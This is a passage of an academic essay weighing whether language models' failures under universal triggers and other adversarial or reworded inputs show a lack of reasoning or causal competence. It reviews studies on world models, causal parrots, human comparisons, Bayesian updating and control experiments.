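Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many goals in one environment instead of adapting to shifts. Suppose an agent can pursue any goal with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

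$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 101, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and at most 0.10 for an agent that succeeds half as often. An agent can therefore fail often at long tasks and still have an accurate model of its environment. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action does not need such a model.

The same study offers direct evidence against the converse, that an agent with a world model must be robust. The researchers trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition. The researchers could still recover accurate transition probabilities from agents whose average regret on long goals was low. They also note that an agent may have a world model but fail because of errors in planning.

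These models contain less information than the causal models in the original theorem. They predict what follows an action but may not show which of two simultaneous events causes the other.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the input identifies the agent's environment, so the agent must keep any such information in its memory.

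In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) showed that low regret on average is enough, so the agent does not have to do well on every task. He also proved that even perfect knowledge of what each action does is not generally enough to answer counterfactual questions.

The earlier question about the patient who took a drug and recovered shows why. Suppose half of all patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, in which case she would have recovered anyway. Or it may cure half of the patients and prevent the other half from recovering, in which case she would not have recovered without it. The answer to every question about interventions is the same in both cases. So an agent could choose perfectly between giving and withholding the drug without being able to say whether this patient would have recovered without it.

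### Wide failure and causal parrots

The corrupted channel can explain one kind of failure, but not every kind. Suppose an agent also makes bad predictions after someone clearly tells it that the valve has jammed shut, that the sprinkler has been moved to another field or that it has rained all week. A correct causal model would help in all of these cases, so if the agent had one, each failure would need a separate explanation. Wide failure across ordinary, clearly described shifts is therefore evidence, though not proof, that the agent lacks a good causal model. Tests that change the rules of familiar tasks come closer to providing this evidence than triggers do.

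Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, go further and argue that even correct answers do not show causal understanding. They start from a known result that observations cannot settle what interventions would do without added causal assumptions. A model trained only on text can still learn causal facts, because text contains the conclusions of people who have studied causes. For example, a language model can learn from an encyclopedia article that altitude affects temperature, which a scientist can infer from measurements. They conjecture that when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced its training error.

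If they are right, the field agent's correct answers about the valve would prove little if it had read them somewhere. Yamin and colleagues found behaviour that this view predicts. In some of their stories, causes had unusual effects, such as a stressful job leading to greater happiness. GPT-4o often answered according to what usually happens rather than what happened in the story. Yet restating the causal chain greatly raised its accuracy, which suggests that it could do more than repeat familiar facts.

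Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a model's answers to causal facts in its training data is infeasible or at least extremely difficult. Their experiments test only whether models answer correctly. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got nine right and GPT-4 got all 20, although GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", while GPT-3 got none right. The training data is unlikely to have contained facts about a Quab, so this small result counts against the conjecture in its strict form. A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 had learned the verbal pattern of such questions.

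*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites a test built from news that models had not seen in training. Even strong models lost much of their accuracy on it. The loss fits the parrot account, but missing background knowledge could also explain some of it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) likewise argues that models learn causal relations as associations between words, but accepts that these associations are often enough to imitate human causal reasoning.

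Richens and Everitt's theorem does not depend on how an agent acquired its knowledge. If a model learned everything from encyclopedias but chose well under every mixture of interventions, its choices would still contain a causal model as the theorem defines it. The disagreement is therefore about how far a model's knowledge extends. A parrot should fail when a question combines interventions in a way nobody has written about, while a model with general causal knowledge should still answer correctly. Testing this requires many new and clearly described changes to the valve, the field and whatever else affects the outcome, and a trigger describes no such change.

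## When a failure counts as evidence of missing competence

A model that cannot reason will usually fail under attack, but a model that can reason may fail too. A failure's value as evidence therefore depends on how often a competent model would fail the same test and on whether the task required any reasoning.

### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases on these points.

| Case | What the researchers did | Best-supported cause of the errors | Did the task need reasoning? | What the failure says about competence |
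|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Put three fixed words before each sentence | Unclear, possibly learned links between words and labels | Very little | Almost nothing about reasoning |
| Inference (SNLI) | Put one word before the hypothesis | Dataset bias and a word-overlap heuristic | Yes, but single words gave away many labels | These models learned poor rules, though better data might have taught them better ones |
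| Reading (SQuAD) | Planted a fixed answer in every paragraph | A heuristic that matches answer types and nearby words | Usually not | Little, since training seldom called for more than matching |
| Text continuation (GPT-2) | Put a nearly meaningless string before the text | Undecided between associations in the training data and feature interference | No, and there was no correct answer | Nothing about reasoning |
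| Mathematics (CatAttack) | Added an irrelevant or misleading sentence | Distraction, with chance explaining part of the effect | Yes, several steps | Some difficulty in ignoring text, but the models still solved most problems |
| Changed rules | Used an unfamiliar number base or alphabet | Reliance on familiar cases, sometimes with too little room to compute | Yes | More than the other cases, though some newer models do far better |

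The size of a drop in performance is a poor guide to whether the model lacks competence. Some of the biggest drops were on SNLI, where the training data had rewarded models for relying on single words. The tests with changed rules bear most directly on competence, because the new rule affects the correct answer and nobody searched for wording that would make the model fail.

### How a competent model can fail

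Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means the ability is missing. Psychologists distinguish performance from competence both when people fail and when they succeed. According to Millière and Rathkopf, AI researchers almost always make this distinction only for successes. These researchers ask whether a model found a right answer by some trick, but seldom whether it gave a wrong answer for a reason unrelated to the ability. The paper describes three kinds of auxiliary factor that can cause such failures in language models.

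A model may fail a test of an ability it has because the test also demands something else. Hu and Frank (2024) wanted to know whether models can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". They asked some models which sentence was better English, and they also compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produced better results. Judging grammar in words is a separate skill from using it, much as a child can speak correctly without being able to explain why.

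Limited computation can also cause a failure. A student may fail to solve a problem in her head and then solve it at once with pen and paper. Similarly, a standard language model cannot solve many multi-step problems if it has to answer immediately, but it can solve more of them if it writes the steps down.

A model can also use more computation without writing more text. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can repeat its internal processing before it chooses a word. In one test, it had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions, the model preferred the answer "jars". With more, it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". The extra repetitions gave it no new information about jars, so the early mistake did not show that the model couldn't solve the problem.

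The remaining factor is interference, in which a model has a mechanism that can solve the problem, but another process disrupts that mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who struggles with a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way.

### Memorised answers alongside a general method

The clearest examples of interference come from small networks that learn modular addition, which starts again from zero after a certain number. Clocks work this way, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do modular addition and examined their internal workings.

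Millière and Rathkopf describe a network that memorised answers from its training data and also developed a general method that works for any sum. Even after it had developed the general method, the network did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered. Its accuracy improved later in training, in a "cleanup" phase that removed the memorised answers.

Suppose, for example, that a network scores each possible answer and chooses the one with the highest score. For a new sum, its general method of addition adds 4 points to the correct answer, but leftover memorised associations add 6 points to a wrong one, so the network gets the sum wrong. If further training removes these associations, the network gets the sum right, even though its method of addition has not changed.

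Before the cleanup, the network had high accuracy on familiar sums and low accuracy on new ones. A network that had only memorised answers and had no general method would produce the same pattern. Researchers could distinguish the two cases only by looking inside the network.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even fully trained networks may contain several methods for the same sums, some more general than others, and that these methods can interfere with each other.

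These networks show that a network can have a general method and still fail. Because they are tiny and do only one task, they do not show that the same thing happens when a trigger misleads a large language model. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a general method is what makes a system competent, even if it adds in a way no person would. A huge table of memorised sums would not count as competent, because it has no answer for a sum that isn't in the table.

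### How people do on similar tests

If people also fail a test, the test is probably not a good measure of whether someone can reason. But the comparison is fair only if people and models take the test under similar conditions.

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The model has to match the inner verb, "holds", with "man" and the outer verb, "are", with "keys". Without "near the cabinet", it almost always got the inner verb right. With those words, it did worse than chance when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. People in an earlier study of Italian stayed above chance on similar sentences. The researchers concluded that the models had a basic weakness with nested structure.

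However, the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had to respond without any examples. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how Lampinen (2023) made the conditions more equal by showing Chinchilla, a larger model, several example sentences before each test. Chinchilla then did better than the people had, even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people had performed near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after training.

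Chinchilla's size probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2 and had not beaten chance in the same condition. The examples may have taught Chinchilla something about the task instead of only revealing an ability it already had. But practice may have taught the people something too, so their results are not evidence of an ability that the models lack.

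People also make mistakes that look like a failure to think. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the story is about Noah. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that early language models gave the same answer. They compare this with a riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon cannot operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The usual solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models often gave this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died. In both cases, the familiar answer seems to come before any check of the details. Few would conclude from people's answers about Moses that people cannot reason.

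People can often guess how a classifier labelled an adversarial image, even though many of these images look meaningless to people and so seem to reveal a bigger difference between people and classifiers. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed people 48 strange patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects. When asked which of two labels the classifier had chosen, people guessed correctly 74% of the time. The researchers suggest that people distinguish between what something looks like and what it appears to be. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to choose a label from its list, so its output cannot reflect this distinction.

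This agreement was fragile. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that when people could choose from all 48 labels, they matched the classifier on only about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing.

In their own experiment, they showed people ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. People agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random. When those labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the classifier labelled a pattern containing a bright orange curve a volcano, but "table lamp" fits about as well. The classifier was more than 99% confident in its labels. People were probably using colour and shape to rule out unlikely options, and most of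 the patterns did not look like one particular object to them.

A test can also hide what people understand. Earlier researchers had distorted voice commands so that a speech-recognition system still recognized them but no listener could write them down. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, gave listeners easier tasks with these recordings. Listeners could tell the distorted speech from the same recordings played backwards, finish familiar phrases and solve simple sums. Writing down every word was too demanding a test of whether they had understood anything, just as answering questions about grammar was too demanding a test for some models.

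### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The most direct attempt to fool people with adversarial images succeeded only when the viewers had very little time. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to mislead ten image classifiers, each with an added stage that imitates the blur of the human eye. They showed people each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

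People made more mistakes with the altered pictures, and not simply because the alterations made the pictures harder to see. As a control, the researchers also added the same alterations upside down. In the test with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the normal alterations than with the inverted ones. The alterations also influenced people when neither label was right. When the researchers altered a picture of an aeroplane to look like a dog to the classifiers, people chose "dog" over "cat" more often than expected by chance.

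With unlimited time, people generally recognised the altered pictures correctly. The short display probably prevents the brain from using many of its feedback connections, so it processes the picture more like an image classifier, in a single pass. Comparing a classifier with people who see the pictures briefly is therefore reasonable. A reasoning model can go back over a problem many times before it answers, so a fairer comparison is with a person who has time to think. However, extra time does not reliably protect models, and some vision-language models were easier to distract after training in step-by-step reasoning.

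People, however, have not faced the same kind of attack. An attacker can calculate how each change to an input will affect a network, but nobody can do this for a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues made images that fooled classifiers and tested whether they also fooled people. They acknowledge that people with unlimited time may be more robust, or may be vulnerable to other images that this method cannot find. We therefore don't know how well people would withstand an attack designed specifically for them.

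### How much a failure should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much evidence a failure provides. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose that an attacker searches for the most damaging trigger, and that the search defeats 95% of models without the ability and 80% of models with it. Someone who thinks it equally likely that a model has or lacks the ability should then update as follows:

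$$P(\text{no ability}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{0.95\times 0.5}{0.95\times 0.5+0.80\times 0.5}\approx 0.54$$

If 80% of competent models fail a test, a failure raises the probability that a model lacks the ability only from 50% to 54%. If a controlled test removes most of the other causes of failure, so that only 10% of competent models fail, the probability rises to 90%.

The same method shows how much a success would prove. The table again starts from 50%.

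| Test | Fails without the ability | Fails with the ability | After a failure, chance that the ability is missing | After a success, chance that the ability is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case search | 95% | 80% | 54% | 80% |
| Controlled test | 95% | 10% | 90% | 95% |

We learn more from a worst-case search when the model survives it. Only 5% of models without the ability would survive, compared with 20% of models with it, so a survivor is four times as likely to have the ability as to lack it.

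On these numbers, a critic who starts out 80% sure that a model cannot reason should be 83% sure after a successful attack, and a defender who starts out 20% sure should be 23% sure. Both can respond correctly to the evidence and still disagree almost as much as before, which helps explain why triggers have not settled the argument.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 80% of competent models would fail. If only 40% would, a failure would raise the probability of missing competence from 50% to 70%.

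The figure could be high, since one artificial network had learned almost the right rule but failed under attack because it had too little room to store its totals. A similar network with enough room resisted attack, so the true figure will differ between kinds of system. It will also depend on how freely the attacker can change the input.

### Many failures and one explanation

Fodor does not rest his case on any single attack. He collects failures from many tests and argues that superficial heuristics would explain them all:

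- GPT-4 scored 0% on two of five versions of a task about people's mistaken beliefs, but nearly 100% on slightly different versions.
- ChatGPT changed between 20% and 40% of its answers to questions about facts and sentence meanings when researchers reworded the questions slightly.
- GPT-4's accuracy on a logic problem fell from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and reordered the premises.

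A defender could excuse each result separately, but a single explanation for all of them is more attractive. Ten independent failures, each only as informative as one found by worst-case search, would together raise the probability that the ability is missing from 50% to 85%. But the failures are probably not independent. If one weakness, such as oversensitivity to wording, causes all ten, they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single failure.

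Fodor's most persuasive example is harder to explain away. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2023), researchers trained BERT on logic problems until it solved new ones of the same kind almost perfectly. They then tested it on problems generated by a slightly different sampling method. Both methods drew from the same set of possible problems, and people could not see any overall difference between the problems they produced. Yet BERT's accuracy dropped sharply, falling nearly to chance on the harder problems.

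The format and the type of problem had not changed, so the failure probably did not come from an extra task demand or a limit on computation. The researchers also identified statistical patterns in the training problems and showed that BERT had used them. Someone could still argue that BERT had a general method that these patterns overrode, as in the modular-addition networks, but they would need evidence that the method existed.

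Fodor also doubts that written reasoning reveals a hidden ability. He cites a study in which researchers inserted a mistake early in a model's reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, the model still gave the same final answer more than 60% of the time, so it often seems not to have relied on the written steps.

In another study Fodor cites, training a Llama model to write out its steps raised its accuracy on an arithmetic task from 79% to 95%. When researchers replaced the steps with meaningless filler, accuracy was still 94%. Fodor concludes that the content of the steps did not matter. The result is evidence against assuming that a model's written steps show how it reached its answer, but it also fits the idea that the model had mainly needed more computation, since the filler gave it more tokens to process before it answered.

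### Proofs of open problems

In February 2025, when reasoning models were new, Fodor argued that they combine steps from their training data according to complex heuristics and do not learn the underlying structure of problems. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

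These results avoid Fodor's main objections to benchmarks. He worries that models have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. He also notes that a test with numerical answers does not check the reasoning. The solution to an open problem cannot have been in the training data, and mathematicians can check every step of a proof.

A system that could not reason mathematically would almost never produce such a proof. Suppose, for illustration, that a system with the ability had a one in ten chance of producing it, and a system without the ability had a one in 1,000 chance. A single success would then raise the probability that the system has the ability from 50% to 99%. A company may try many problems and announce only its successes, which makes luck a little more plausible. But a long proof has to be right at every step, so luck is still a poor explanation. Failed attempts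 are better evidence of how reliable a system is than of whether it can do mathematics at all.

The proofs are evidence about the systems that produced them. They do not show that the old SNLI and SQuAD models could reason, and they do not test causal or counterfactual competence. They also do not refute one part of Fodor's position, which is that language models lack *robust* competence. He expects such competence to be consistent across changes in wording, format and context. A system could prove a new theorem and still make mistakes on an easy problem when its wording changes. It would be competent in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, which requires only a capacity under ideal conditions, but not in Fodor's.

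To weigh the two kinds of evidence properly, researchers would have to attack the same system that produced a proof. Results from GPT-5.4, also from 2026, suggest how one system can be both strong and weak. It solved nearly all the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, but rewording the descriptions of the longest lines of people made it much less accurate. The rewording was not a search for triggers, so it provides little evidence of how GPT-5.4 would do under attack.

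### What each side should specify in advance

Appeals to auxiliary factors can go too far. If a defender can blame every failure on some such factor, no failure counts against the claim that the model has the ability, and the claim becomes untestable.

Anyone who counts a model's success on a test as evidence of competence must also count failure on the same test as at least weak evidence against it. If failure were no evidence at all, competent models would fail the test as often as incompetent ones. They would then also pass it equally often, so success would be no evidence either.

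A defender can avoid this problem by answering several questions before the test:

- **What is the ability, and which tasks should show it?** Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. "Can add" might mean that a model can add in base 10, in any base, or in any base without practice. A model that fails in base 9 counts against only some of these claims.
- **Which factor will interfere, and what evidence is there for it apart from the failure?** Models have often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". They receive the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters, and one can confirm this without looking at their answers. The explanation also predicts that they should do better when someone spells out the word.
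- **What help can the model have?** Room to write down steps removes a limit on computation, but a worked solution would do the reasoning for the model. Between these lie harder cases, such as letting a model run code to find positions in a shuffled alphabet.
- **How much should performance recover, and what result would count against the ability?** If accuracy stays low after the factor is gone, the defender should not simply name another one.

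Interference is the hardest factor to test in this way because a network with a suppressed method can give the same answers as one with no method. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how a model behaves, what information its internal activity contains and whether the model uses that information. Evidence of use is the strongest but is scarce, partly because researchers need access to a model's weights to obtain it. A defender who blames interference should say which internal process is responsible and predict what will happen when researchers remove it.

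The pattern of errors can also help show whether a competence is missing. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of someone who uses a map of Toronto with the compass directions reversed. This person will reliably get lost despite having a map. Someone without a map would also get lost, but less predictably. If a defender of the model can predict which wrong answers it will give, and explain why an intact ability would lead to them, those errors are better evidence about the ability than a low score alone.

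Critics who say that a model succeeds only because it has seen similar problems should also say how different a new problem has to be. Grzankowski and colleagues use tests of mistaken beliefs as an example. Changing the characters' names may not make a problem new enough, while an entirely different situation might. If critics respond to every success by asking for a less familiar problem, no success can count against their view.

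## Control experiments that separate the explanations

Several explanations fit a wrong answer after a trigger equally well, but they imply different results when an experimenter changes the added text, the training data, the facts of the problem or the network itself. Researchers have tried all these kinds of controls, though mostly on failures that did not involve a universal trigger.

### Neutral text of equal length

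The easiest control replaces the trigger with neutral text of the same length. The experimenter runs each problem many times in three versions: unchanged, with the neutral text and with the trigger. If all three produce about the same number of errors, the trigger's apparent effect was chance. If the neutral text adds as many errors as the trigger, the cause is the extra length or the unusual form of the input. If only the trigger adds errors, its content matters. Dataset bias, feature interference and distraction all predict this last result, so this control cannot distinguish between them.

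Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, ran a version of this control on universal triggers. They trained ELECTRA-small, a small relative of BERT, on SNLI and put one word in front of each hypothesis, either a trigger found by attacking ESIM or a random word from the dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Correct label | Unchanged | Random word | Trigger |
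|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23 | 71.20 | 25.78 |
| Neutral | 86.70 | 83.98 | 25.76 |
| Contradiction | 91.06 | 91.57 | 83.63 |

A formula from *Back to the Question* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, can divide such a drop into two parts. That study compared distracting images with black images of the same size. If $\Delta$ is the loss of accuracy, the share due to content is

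$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{distractor}}-\Delta_{\text{neutral}}}{\Delta_{\text{distractor}}}$$

For the entailment pairs in the table, the share of the drop due to content is (64.45 − 19.03)/64.45, or about 70%. The other 30% would have happened with almost any word. For neutral pairs, the share due to content is 96%.

The weak point is the neutral text, which may itself change the correct label. Verma and Agarwal's random words include "diners" and "road", which might do this just as "championship" might. With a random word in front, the share of entailment pairs that the model labelled neutral rose from 7.65% to 21.85%, and some of those answers may be right. If so, the 70% figure is too low.

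Longer additions raise other problems. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeats a neutral text until it has as many words as the text it replaces, but the number of tokens may still differ, and repeated text is itself unusual. Real documents are a more natural filler. *MUDDLE* (2026) compared random documents with documents of equal length on the same subject as the question. GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed close to its baseline with the random documents, and the same-subject documents lowered it more. The effect was small and varied between models.

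Experimenters should also count changes in both directions. When Jiang and Zhai added irrelevant statements to their ordering problems, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers changed from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Counting only the new errors would make the statements look like a successful attack. Repeated runs of the unchanged problems show how many answers would have changed anyway.

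Detecting a change in a low error rate takes a large sample. An experimenter needs about 1,500 independent attempts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.5% to 3%. CatAttack, with a baseline error rate of about 1.5%, used 225 problems. Running each problem more often helps less than adding new problems, because attempts at the same problem tend to fail together.

### Retraining on changed data

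If a trigger exploits a correlation in the training data, its effect should change when the correlation does. To test this, an experimenter could use a count-based test such as the z-test to choose a suspicious word, for example "nobody" in SNLI, and then train copies of one network on three versions of the data: the original, one in which "nobody" occurs equally often with each label, and one in which it occurs mostly with entailment.

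If dataset bias is the cause, "nobody" should do little to the second network and push the third towards entailment. If feature interference is the cause, a new search should still find strong triggers in all three networks, many of them made of words with no link to a label. If the original network cannot draw inferences, changing how often "nobody" occurs with each label should not help it with pairs that no shortcut can solve. No one seems to have published this full experiment for a universal trigger.

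In the closest result, *Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a single word largely determines whether a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Many reasoning models do this between two markers, and users can tell some of them to skip it. Qwen3-8B solved 71.6% of a set of competition problems with reasoning and 21.3% without. It solved 72.7% when the researchers left out the opening marker but started the response with "Okay".

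Qwen3-8B was trained on reasoning texts that begin with "Okay", and DASD-4B-Thinking on texts that begin with "We need". In DASD-4B-Thinking, later tokens attended most to "We". Yang and colleagues combined the signal for skipping reasoning with one of these words and tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Qwen3-8B scored 92.3% with "Okay" but 82.2% with "We", about the same as without reasoning (83.2%). DASD-4B-Thinking scored 88.8% with "We", compared with 82.4% without reasoning and 90.8% with it.

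Which word works therefore seems to depend on the training template. Models from the Llama and Phi families trained on texts that open with "Okay" also responded to "Okay", so the network's design is a less likely cause. But these are existing models that differ in size and training. A controlled experiment would retrain one model with a new opening word. "Okay" also improves accuracy, so it is not an adversarial trigger.

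Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, changed the training data of a single model, BERT. Its failures on HANS had suggested that it represented the relevant grammar but had not learned from MultiNLI to use it. If so, adding a few training examples of one construction should also improve its performance on others.

Adding 1,215 pairs with subject and object swapped, about 0.4% of the training data, raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Accuracy also rose from 33% to 83% for relative clauses and from 41% to 89% for prepositional phrases, although the added pairs targeted neither. Adding shuffled sentences with random labels did not help, so the gain did not come from extra training alone.

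But accuracy on passive sentences reached only 13%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not represent passives well enough for a small amount of added training data to help. So a model can have one grammatical ability that it does not use while lacking another.

Removing one correlation leaves others, which the network may learn as shortcuts instead. The changed dataset should have the same size and subject matter as the original, and the experimenter should train several copies of the network, since results vary with the random starting weights. Retraining the largest models costs too much, and results from a small model may not apply to them.

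### Brief fine-tuning on the attack

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a cheaper test. It continues the training of a finished model on a small number of examples from the dataset it fails on (the "challenge" data). The experimenter then tests the model on new examples from both the challenge data and the original data. There are three main outcomes:

- **The gap closes.** The model now does well on both. Its original data probably lacked variety, and the model could have learned to handle the challenge.
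- **Nothing changes.** The model still fails on the challenge data, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
- **Accuracy on the original data falls.** The two datasets seem to conflict, perhaps because each rewards a different shortcut.

Liu and colleagues tested DA and ESIM on five sets of altered NLI pairs, and BiDAF and QANet on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences.

| Challenge | What it does | Outcome |
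|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Spelling | Misspells a word | Nothing changes |
| Length | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Nothing changes |
| Numbers | Requires reasoning about quantities | Gap closes, original accuracy falls |
| Distracting sentences | Adds a false lead to a SQuAD paragraph | Gap partly closes, original accuracy falls |

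The phrase "and false is not true" is in effect a universal trigger, written by hand rather than found by search. Training ESIM on just 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, closed more than 90% of the performance gap the phrase caused. So few examples are much more likely to have taught ESIM to ignore the phrase than to reason about negation, which makes its earlier errors poor evidence of a missing ability.

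Verma and Agarwal got the same result with universal triggers. After they trained ELECTRA-small on 6,000 more examples, half with triggers, its accuracy on entailment pairs with triggers rose from 25.78% to 90.13%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs changed by less than two percentage points for every label.

This result fits dataset bias, but the model may only have learned to ignore a few particular words. Verma and Agarwal did not report a new search for triggers against the retrained model. If the cause is interference, such a search should find new triggers about as strong as the old ones, but it should do worse if the model has stopped relying on single words in general. Fine-tuning should also close the gap if the cause is distraction, so it mainly helps to separate a missing ability from the other explanations.

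A model can also close the gap by learning a new shortcut. ESIM closed the gap on the numerical problems after 100 examples, but three simple rules can score over 80% on them. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. If every challenge example has the same label, a model can succeed by always giving that label. Experimenters should therefore test the model on a changed version of the challenge, as Jia and Liang did when they moved their distracting sentences.

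The other outcomes are ambiguous too. If nothing changes, the training may have been too short or the learning rate too low. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) repeated the method with a RoBERTa model that draws inferences from tables, and reported that the change in inputs lowered the model's performance. It suggests that the model exploits patterns in each dataset, original and challenge, that the other lacks.

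### Crossing the trigger with a change in the facts

Combining the trigger with a change in the relevant facts tests invariance and sensitivity in one experiment. It also shows whether the model still responds to the facts when the trigger is present.

Suppose a problem states that Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, and asks whether Ann is taller than Carl. The answer is yes. If the problem states instead that Carl is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Ann, the answer is no. Giving each version with and without the trigger makes four prompts. One can describe a model's answers to all four with

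$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=a+bE+cT+dET$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, or logit, of "yes". It is zero when both answers are equally likely and grows as "yes" becomes more likely. $E$ is 1 when the facts support "yes" and −1 when they support "no". $T$ is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. The other letters are numbers that the experimenter estimates:

- $a$ is the model's general preference for "yes".
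- $b$ is the strength with which the facts move the answer when there is no trigger.
- $c$ is the trigger's push towards "yes" or "no", whatever the facts.
- $d$ is the trigger's influence on the effect of the facts, which becomes $b+d$ when the trigger is present.

The table shows three imaginary models, with the probability of "yes" in per cent.

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | "Yes" correct, no trigger | "No" correct, no trigger | "Yes" correct, trigger | "No" correct, trigger |
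|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias added to working inference | 0 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 12 | 0.03 |
| Ability absent | 3 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 95 | 95 | 12 | 12 |
| Inference disrupted | 0 | 3 | −2 | −3 | 95 | 5 | 12 | 12 |

An ordinary attack would use only problems whose correct answer is "yes". All three models fall from 95% to 12% on those problems, so the results would not distinguish them. The other columns show that the second model answers "yes" 95% of the time even when the correct answer is "no" and there is no trigger, so it never used the facts. The third model uses the facts until the trigger appears, then gives the same answer whether the correct one is "yes" or "no".

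The first model still uses the facts. Its log-odds are 3 and −3 without the trigger and −2 and −8 with it. The two numbers differ by 6 in both cases, so $b$ is 3 and $d$ is zero. The trigger lowers both by 5, which is $c$.

The trigger pushes the first model's answer so far towards "no" that changing the facts can no longer reverse it. Changing the facts moves the probability of "yes" by about 90 percentage points without the trigger but only 12 with it. Percentages are therefore misleading here, because the smaller change makes it look as if the model has lost most of its ability to reason from the facts.

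Dataset bias predicts a large $c$, with $b$ intact if the model also uses the whole text. Distraction predicts that $d$ cancels much of $b$. Interference could produce either pattern, depending on whether the trigger disturbs features that represent the answer or the facts. A missing ability predicts that $b$ is near zero from the start.

No published study seems to have crossed a universal trigger with changed facts in this way, but several have run experiments similar to parts of this design. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measured how models respond to relevant and irrelevant changes in school mathematics problems. If a problem requires 12 + 13, replacing the numbers with 12 and 20 changes the correct answer, while replacing them with 10 and 15 does not.

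The total effect is the overall effect of new numbers on a model's answer. The direct effect is the effect of new numbers that leave the correct answer unchanged. A good model should have a high total effect, which corresponds roughly to a large $b$, and a low direct effect, which corresponds roughly to a small $c$. For a version of GPT-3 called Davinci-003, the direct effect was 0.17 on problems with two numbers, meaning its answer changed in 17% of cases where it should have stayed the same. On problems with three numbers, it was 0.87.

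The higher figure does not necessarily mean that irrelevant features of the numbers influenced the models. The models had to answer immediately, and a model that cannot add three numbers in one step will give different wrong answers to different sums. Stolfo and colleagues changed the numbers and the wording in separate tests, so their results do not give $d$.

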